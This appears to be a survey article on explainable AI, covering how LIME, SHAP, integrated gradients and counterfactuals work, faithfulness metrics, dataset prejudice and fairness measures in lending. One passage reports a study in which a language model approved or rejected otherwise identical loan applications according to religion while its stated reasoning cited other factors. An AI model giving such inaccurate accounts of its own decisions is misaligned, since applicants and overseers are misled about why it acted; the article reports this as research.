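# Checking Whether AI Explanations Are Faithful and Datasets Free of Prejudice: The Tools and Their Reliability

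## Explanation tools and prejudiced data: the basic ideas

Explanation tools try to find out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, such as refusing a loan. Bias tools look for patterns in data that would lead a model to treat one group of people worse than another. Both can mislead. An explanation may list reasons that played no part in the output, and a tidy dataset may be an accurate record of unfair decisions. The two kinds of tool are related because prejudice in the data shapes what a model learns, and auditors use explanations to look for prejudice in the model.

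### Models and the data they learn from

A model here is a function that takes a description of a case, made up of items called features, and returns an output, often a yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1. The recorded outcome of a past case is called its label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels in a collection of past cases, the training data. Developers hold back other cases as test data, to check how well the model does on cases not used in training. A good test score means that the model reproduces the labels of similar cases, but it doesn't reveal faults that the training and test data share.

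A hypothetical lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Group stands for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not put people at a disadvantage. The features include income, debts and home district, and the label is the lender's decision. The lender approved 400 applicants from group A and 60 from group B. District X is home to 150 of the group B applicants and 80 of the group A applicants.

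### How the common tools produce an explanation

A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for debt needs no special tool, because anyone can see how each feature changed the score. In a neural network with millions of internal numbers, people can't see this by looking at the numbers. The most common way to explain such a network is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.

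Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a tool for this called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks simple close up. LIME starts from one input and makes many altered copies, each with some parts switched off at random: a text loses some of its words, a photograph has patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

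$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model under examination, $x$ the original input, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of parts still present in it, $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty on complexity. The formula holds only near $x$. If the model's behaviour bends sharply even there, no linear formula will fit well, although the size of the misfit gives the user some warning.

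In a now-standard example of what such a tool can expose, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier was relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

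SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings: each player receives the average of what that player adds, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. SHAP puts features in the place of players and the model's output in the place of winnings. The contribution of feature $i$ is

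$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

For example, suppose a loan model uses only income and district, and its average score is 0.46. It gives one applicant from District X a score of 0.20. If only her income were known, the average score would be 0.40; if only her district were known, it would be 0.36. Income therefore lowers the score by 0.06 when it is added first and by 0.16 when it is added after district, so its average contribution is −0.11. District lowers the score by 0.10 when it is added first and by 0.20 when it is added after income, so its average contribution is −0.15. The two contributions add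 up to −0.26, which is her score minus the average score.

That exact sum is one of three conditions in Lundberg and Lee's central theorem. The second is that an absent feature gets zero credit. The third is that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it at least as much in every combination of features. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. LIME's regression produces the same values under one particular choice of weights.

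The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. An ordinary model cannot run with income missing, so the software has to fill the gap. It also has to limit how many combinations of features it tries, since 20 features already make over a million. SHAP programs commonly sample the combinations and fill each gap with values drawn as though the features were independent. In real records income and district are usually correlated, so the filled-in applicants may not resemble anyone who ever applied. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that filling gaps independently gives different Shapley values from filling them in line with the known features, unless the features are in fact independent.

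For neural networks, attributions can be computed with less computation by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The simplest gradient methods use the gradient, or its product with the feature's value, as the attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how this fails. A model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although only the feature could have raised the output.

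Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature receives its full credit of 1. The attributions always sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. However, someone must choose the baseline. A black image is a natural candidate for photographs, but a loan model has no obvious equivalent. The baseline could be an applicant with no income or one with average income, and these are different points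 of comparison.

Different tools can thus give different answers even when none of them is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole result to the first number, because that number sets the minimum all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method gives each number half the credit. The researchers concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". The same effect occurs in larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

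A rationale is an explanation without numbers that selects parts of the input as the ones that mattered. For example, it might give two sentences of a film review as the reason for classifying the review as negative. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks, supplies texts in which human annotators marked the snippets that support the right answer. Researchers can then measure how closely a model's rationale matches the human one and, separately, whether the model depended on the parts its rationale selected.

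A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the case of an applicant whom a lender turns down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. The ideal is the smallest sufficient change. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out the search as finding the altered input $x'$ that minimises

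$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures how far the altered input lies from the real one, and $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the desired output counts against staying close. Such a statement tells the applicant how the decision depends on her circumstances and leaves the model's inner workings aside. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and the smallest may be useless to her. Moving out of District X might count as a smaller change than earning half as much again, depending entirely on how $d$ prices a move. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several, chosen with an eye to what the person can actually alter.

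### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. Raters who do not know how the model reached its output have nothing to check the explanation against, and if they did know, they would not need it.

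An example from automated lending shows how far a model's explanation can be from the actual cause of its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other. Its written reasoning cited the debt-to-income ratio both times, as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by general creditworthiness in the approval. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the ratio was the same in both applications, so it cannot account for the different decisions.

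A single pair might differ by chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a million trials. Where the decision differed between versions, only 12.4% of responses included religion as a factor in the reasoning. The effect favoured minority applicants, but that does not make the stated reasons any more accurate.

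A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Real explanations more often lead users to trust wrong answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer can also come with an accurate account of the bad reasoning behind it.

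Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it must differ from the model somewhere, and the practical question is whether it is close enough for its intended use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls evaluating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers have only indirect tests, which make different assumptions about what a faithful explanation must get right.

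### Three forms of prejudice in a dataset

*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) defines prejudice as statistical dependence, mainly between a protected attribute and the outcome. The loan records contain prejudice in this sense. The lender approved 460 of 1,000 applicants, or 46%. If approval had been independent of group, about 92 of the 200 applicants in group B would have received a loan, but only 60 did.

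Dependence alone does not establish unfairness, since group B might have had heavier debts. In the everyday sense, prejudice in a dataset is a pattern that would lead a model to treat a group worse without good reason, and judging whether a reason is good requires knowledge from outside the dataset. The statistical meaning still matters because a model can enlarge a dependence in its training data. Kamishima and colleagues describe census records in which about 30% of men but only 11% of women had a high income, a gap of 0.19. A simple classifier trained on the records predicted high incomes with a gap of about 0.34. With sex removed from the features, the gap was still 0.28.

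A group is underrepresented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population the model will serve. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of images of skin conditions, 86% of the images show light skin and 14% show dark skin. A model trained on them would have too few examples of dark skin for a clinic where more than 14% of patients are dark-skinned. Group B's 20% share of the invented lender's data is too small only if the group will make up more than 20% of future applicants.

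How much harm underrepresentation does is less certain than it sounds. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed every dark-skinned image from the training part of Fitzpatrick17k and tested the resulting model on images of both light and dark skin. The gap between the two groups in the share of real conditions detected rose from 9 percentage points to 11, a change within the noise. The effect was mostly small in their other datasets too. The one large exception was a census income dataset, where leaving out all women widened the gap from 8 points to 21.

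Label bias, where recorded outcomes are wrong more often or in a worse direction for one group, did far more damage in the same experiments. When Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the positive labels for dark skin to negative, the gap in Fitzpatrick17k rose to 16 points, and to 28 when they changed them all. The errors all ran against one group, which is the most harmful kind, so the figures are a poor guide to the effect of random mistakes. But real labels can also err in one direction. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of American crime data, where police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, so arrest records overstate offending by Black residents relative to others. A model trained on those records learns where police were active.

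Lending has a similar problem because the label is usually someone's earlier decision. In its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company had designed one model, at least in part, to replicate earlier decisions in which underwriters had wide discretion and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, in a settlement announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

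The Earnest case also includes an example of a proxy, a feature or combination of features from which a protected attribute can be inferred. Until September 2017, one of the company's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General's Office, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalized. The office also alleged that the menu from which staff chose the reason for a refusal had at times lacked educational factors like this one, and that staff picked another reason when the real one was missing. A refused applicant could therefore receive a notice that gave a different reason and never learn that her college had counted against her.

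In the invented records, District X is the proxy for group membership. Group B makes up 65% of the district's applicants (150 of 230) but 6% of applicants from everywhere else (50 of 770). If a lender deletes the group column but keeps the district, its staff can no longer see each applicant's group, but the model still has most of that information. An attribution such as the −0.15 for district in the SHAP example may therefore reflect something about the place, or it may be a penalty for belonging to group B.

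### Measuring the gap between groups

The statistical parity difference is the gap between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes. With $\hat Y=1$ for a favourable prediction, it is

$$\text{SPD}=P(\hat Y=1\mid A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid B)$$

The same subtraction works on the labels in a dataset. The lender approved 400 of 800 applicants in group A (50%) and 60 of 200 in group B (30%), a difference of 20 percentage points. Some auditors prefer the ratio, which here is 30/50, or 0.6.

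Statistical parity ignores whether the predictions were right. The equalized odds difference brings this in. Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a favourable recorded outcome to whom the model gives a favourable prediction, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same share among people with an unfavourable recorded outcome. The measure is the larger of the two gaps:

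$$\text{EOD}=\max\bigl(|\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B|,\;|\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B|\bigr)$$

In general a model cannot bring both differences to zero when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of favourable recorded outcomes. The loan records show why. Suppose the equalized odds difference is zero, so that both groups have the same true-positive rate $t$ and the same false-positive rate $u$. The model then approves a share $0.5t+0.5u$ of group A and $0.3t+0.7u$ of group B, and the statistical parity difference is

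$$(0.5t+0.5u)-(0.3t+0.7u)=0.2\,(t-u)$$

For a model that reproduces every label, $t$ is 1, $u$ is 0, and the difference is the full 20 points. With $t=0.8$ and $u=0.2$, the difference is 12 points. It reaches zero only when $t$ equals $u$, which means the model approves people with good and bad recorded outcomes at the same rate and is no better than a lottery. Popoola and Sheppard cite a related result that statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration cannot all hold when base rates are unequal. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same actual success rate in every group.

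The choice between the measures therefore depends on how far the labels can be trusted. Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If the hypothetical lender had wrongly refused creditworthy people in group B, a model that copied its decisions exactly would have an equalized odds difference of zero while still approving 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

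## Deciding what a faithful explanation must get right

Suppose a sentiment model gives the film review "truly good great" a score of 0.9 for being positive. One tool gives "good" as the rationale, and another gives "truly". Before testing which is more faithful, an auditor has to decide what a one-word rationale means. It could mean that the word alone is enough to produce the score, or that the score would fall without it. Both interpretations are reasonable, but in this case they support different words.

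### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

The *ERASER* researchers gave each of these claims its own criterion. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the full input, $x_R$ the input with only the rationale $R$ left in, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input with the rationale deleted. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

A good rationale has a low sufficiency value, which means that the rationale alone nearly restores the score, and a high comprehensiveness value, which means that the model depended on what the rationale contains.

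The hypothetical model scores 0.5 when given no words or only "truly". It scores 0.8 when given "good", "great" or both, and 0.9 if "truly" is added. The rationale "good" therefore has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because "truly great" still scores 0.9. For "truly", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. So "good" is the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness.

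Both results are correct. "Good" and "great" are interchangeable, so deleting one has no effect while the other remains. "Truly" has no effect alone but strengthens any word it accompanies.

One solution is to require both properties. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a paper on models that process networks of linked items, combines a sufficiency score and a necessity score using the harmonic mean, an average that is zero whenever either score is zero. Under this measure, "good" would score zero, while the longer rationale "good great", with a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, would do well. But giving the two claims equal weight is also a choice that needs to be justified.

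Feature attributions make a more detailed claim because they contain numbers. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how badly those numbers predict the effect of changing the input:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a change drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$ that the tester chooses, and $x-I$ is the changed input. The product $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in score that the attributions predict. If the changes are word deletions, this product is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. The formula squares the gap between the predicted and actual fall and averages over the changes, so a lower value is better.

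The choice of $\mu$ can reverse the ranking of two explanations. If the tester deletes one word at a time from the review, the score falls by 0.1 for "truly" and by 0 for each of the others. Attributions of 0.1, 0 and 0 then have an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values (about 0.07 for "truly" and 0.17 for each of the others) have an infidelity of about 0.019. If the tester deletes all three words together, the score falls by 0.4, which is the sum of the Shapley values. Their infidelity is then 0, while the first set of attributions has an infidelity of 0.09.

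These reversals can occur even in an ordinary model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a four-feature model whose score never falls when a feature is added. For each pair of criteria among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they find two explanations of the same output that the criteria rank in opposite orders. Of the three attributions compared, the one with a perfect infidelity of 0 ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

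### Three choices behind every criterion

Shanklin and colleagues propose describing any such criterion by three choices. The tester decides which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

where $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ grades the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of the eight show the range:

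| Criterion | What the tester compares with the full input | Favourable response | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed copies | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Copies with random sets of features replaced | The score falls further when the replaced features have larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | A copy without the rationale | The score falls | One comparison |
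| Area over the perturbation curve | Copies with more and more of the top-ranked features altered | The score falls early | Average |
| Sufficiency | A copy with only the rationale | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Copies with changes to low-ranked features | The score stays the same | Average |

Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve give higher scores for the same response and differ only in the comparisons they use. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both use the size of the attributions, but only infidelity depends on their overall scale, so doubling every attribution can make infidelity much worse without changing the correlation.

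Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model, but that its details depend on what the explanation is for. A list of words or numbers doesn't make a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy, so the explanation's purpose has to determine the claim. Their framework covers only attributions and rationales for a model that stays fixed, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model without certain features.

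### The reasons a US lender must give

Their main case is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B implements it.

The law requires the reasons to be faithful to the decision. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, however plausible another reason might be, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The allegations about Earnest's incomplete menu of reasons concern this settled requirement.

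Recent rule changes did not remove this duty. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it deleted the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The notification requirement and its official interpretation remain in force.

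A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and no particular method of choosing the reasons is required. Shanklin and colleagues examine one such method, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Choosing reasons this way is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation, so a lender that uses the method also adopts a definition of faithfulness.

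The lender must choose which approved profile to compare the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the regulator's two example methods supports them, since it compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average of all applicants, so the law favours a profile near the threshold but does not require it.

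How an explanation should treat factors that act together is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

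Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged, so neither would appear in the notice. The law does not specify how to handle either case. A lender can defend the Shapley ranking as a fair division of the score difference, but it still has to explain why a fair division should determine which factors the notice lists.

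### Legitimate definitions or unreliable metrics

The disagreement could also mean that the metrics don't work. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) evaluated four of them on decision trees, which reach an output through a chain of simple tests. They trained the trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. Each test used one pixel of an image, so the researchers could read off which pixels had determined each output. They then scored these known-correct explanations with the metrics.

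Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on images with black backgrounds and on images with textured ones. On black backgrounds, where they took 1 as a perfect result for the first three metrics, faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79, the related faithfulness estimate averaged 0.78, and region perturbation (the area over the perturbation curve for image regions) averaged 0.22. Infidelity, for which 0 is perfect, averaged 6.0 and ranged from 0 to 481 on individual images. On textured backgrounds, average faithfulness correlation fell to 0.30 and average faithfulness estimate to 0.49, average infidelity rose to 86 million, and region perturbation barely changed. The researchers concluded that such metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

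Part of this shortfall supports Shanklin and colleagues instead. The explanations weighted each pixel by how well its test had sorted the training images. These weights were not predictions of how far the output would change, which is what infidelity measures. Region perturbation averages the fall in the output, and that average need not reach 1 for a correct explanation. The drop in faithfulness correlation between black and textured backgrounds is harder to excuse, because the explanations were equally correct in both experiments. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to the unnatural images the metrics create by blacking out pixels.

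A metric can also fail by giving every explanation the same score. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that classify documents, extract information from them and answer questions about them. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to almost all the methods. Monotonicity, a pass-or-fail metric, failed most explanations because even slight noise broke the required pattern. Neither correlated with the other faithfulness metrics, and the researchers judged both unsuitable for this setting. Five others, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve, agreed strongly with each other.

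Even strong agreement calls for some caution. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that rankings diverge most when a metric and an explanation tool use the same mechanism. Occlusion, which covers part of an input and records the change in output, does well on metrics that do the same. It was the most faithful method overall in tests by Saifullah and colleagues, but some of its lead may come from this match.

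Metrics for written explanations have a similar problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to the explanations of four language models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The metrics disagreed in 48% of cases on average. In about two thirds of those cases, the first metric rated the explanation faithful and the second rated it unfaithful, so a developer could report considerably better results by choosing the first.

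*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health care, draws the strictest conclusion and excludes existing faithfulness metrics until someone validates them. It keeps a robustness metric, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Robustness is different from faithfulness, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly robust whatever the model did.

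The two views are largely compatible. Choosing a claim determines which metric is relevant, but the auditor must still check that the metric works on the model and data in question, because a metric that can't distinguish between explanations is useless under any definition of faithfulness.

### How often explanation tools disagree

Explanation tools also conflict with one another, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several tools to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because different tools use different scales.

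The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" defines rank agreement, which counts a feature only if it holds the same position in two explanations' lists of top features. The paper then compares six explanation tools, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images.

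How much the tools disagreed depended heavily on the data. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same image regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of only 0.001.

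Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to decide. Averaging the explanations is no better. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME had eight features in common among their top ten for the whole dataset, but LIME ranked owning a home first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. According to the study, averaging two such rankings produces a new one that reflects neither of them.

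Some apparent disagreements between tools arise simply because one tool's results vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same predictions and found that even the top-ranked feature could change. An auditor should therefore run each tool several times before comparing it with another.

Different models can also reach the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to compare pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the top three features. In census data, sex could be among the top three for one model but not the other, so an audit would flag only the first. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, so an auditor must test the model that the organisation uses.

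Tools build in different assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, so Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions along with the attributions. The checklist lets a reader see whether two tools were used to answer the same question, though it doesn't settle which explanation to use.

### Software and catalogues

Several packages compute these metrics automatically. Quantus and OpenXAI handle several kinds of data, while *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a package for text. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest catalogue, VXAI.

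| Resource | What it tests | Current state | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Feature attributions, with 27 metrics for properties including faithfulness, robustness and complexity | Software described in a 2023 paper; researchers still used it in 2026 | No text-specific metrics as of May 2025; its versions of four metrics marked down correct explanations in the decision-tree tests |
| OpenXAI | Feature attributions, with 11 metrics for faithfulness and stability | Software described in a 2022 paper; the source of the prediction-gap criterion above | No text-specific metrics as of May 2025; no measure of complexity |
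| EvalxNLP | Eight attribution methods for text classifiers, with nine metrics for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity | Public code and tutorials since May 2025; includes three datasets with human rationales | No text generation, rationale-only methods or robustness metrics at release |
| VXAI | A catalogue of 41 metric groups from 362 publications, covering many types of explanation | Published in January 2026, with an interactive website | Describes metrics but does not run them; leaves out evaluations with human participants |

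Quantus works on tables as well as images. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used it to compare three tools and found that LIME's explanations varied widely and had low faithfulness at the settings tested.

A catalogue's groupings don't show which metrics are interchangeable. DFKI, the German research centre behind the VXAI catalogue, groups infidelity with faithfulness correlation on its website because both compare an attribution with the model's response to changed inputs. In document tests by Saifullah and colleagues, the two metrics did not correlate at all.

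Users of the packages still have to choose the relevant property themselves. When Dhaini and colleagues ran EvalxNLP on film reviews, DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods, had the best faithfulness scores overall. Integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP came closest to the passages that human annotators had marked. A user who chose by plausibility would therefore have picked SHAP, despite its lower faithfulness scores.

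## Changing the input to test an explanation

If an explanation correctly names the features behind an output, removing those features should change the output more than removing other features would. A perturbation test checks this by altering the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct explanation in advance, so these tests suit ordinary models, whose workings nobody knows.

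### A test step by step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, work through a test on the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The steps are:

1. Run the model on the full text. It gives a score of 0.78 for being positive.
2. Rank the words by the explanation and select the top ones, here "gorgeous" and "seductive".
3. Delete all the other words and run the model again. The score is now 0.72.
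4. Run the model on an empty text, to find the score it gives without any evidence. This is 0.50.
5. Calculate how much of the original signal the selected words retain:

$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}\approx 0.79$$

6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with 50 random selections of two words. If the explanation's words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 46/50, or 92%.

Without the random selections, the 79% would be hard to interpret, because any two words might retain about as much. The comparison also gives a p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance. Four random selections did at least as well as the explanation, so

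$$p=\frac{1+4}{1+50}\approx 0.10$$

A 92% win rate on a single text is weak evidence. Even an explanation that beat all 50 selections would have a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. Basu and Chakraborty average the win rate over 500 texts for each task.

This version keeps the selected words, so it measures sufficiency and not comprehensiveness.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The result of a single test depends on how many features the tester selects. With images, testers usually remove more and more of the picture instead of choosing one number. To draw a deletion curve, they remove the highest-ranked regions first and plot the model's score against the share removed. If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

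For example, suppose a picture has four equal regions and the model gives the whole picture a score of 0.9. If removing the regions one by one in one explanation's order lowers the score to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area under the deletion curve is 0.275. If another explanation's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.575, which is worse.

*READ* (2026), a paper on video models, illustrates current practice. It measures both curves at 14 levels, from one sixteenth to fourteen sixteenths of the video, and subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

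A score that combines the insertion and deletion curves can hide a disagreement between them. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored 11 attribution methods on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One method, ISA, ranked first on insertion but tenth on deletion.

Some methods also do well because they search for a good score directly. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading methods on insertion and deletion cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Part of their lead may therefore come from how closely these methods resemble the metrics, as with occlusion in the document tests.

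### Why removing features can mislead

The main flaw in these tests is that they have to replace pixels rather than remove them, usually with black or an average colour, which may produce an out-of-distribution input. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that tells black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat may add evidence for "black cat", so the score could rise when an important region is covered.

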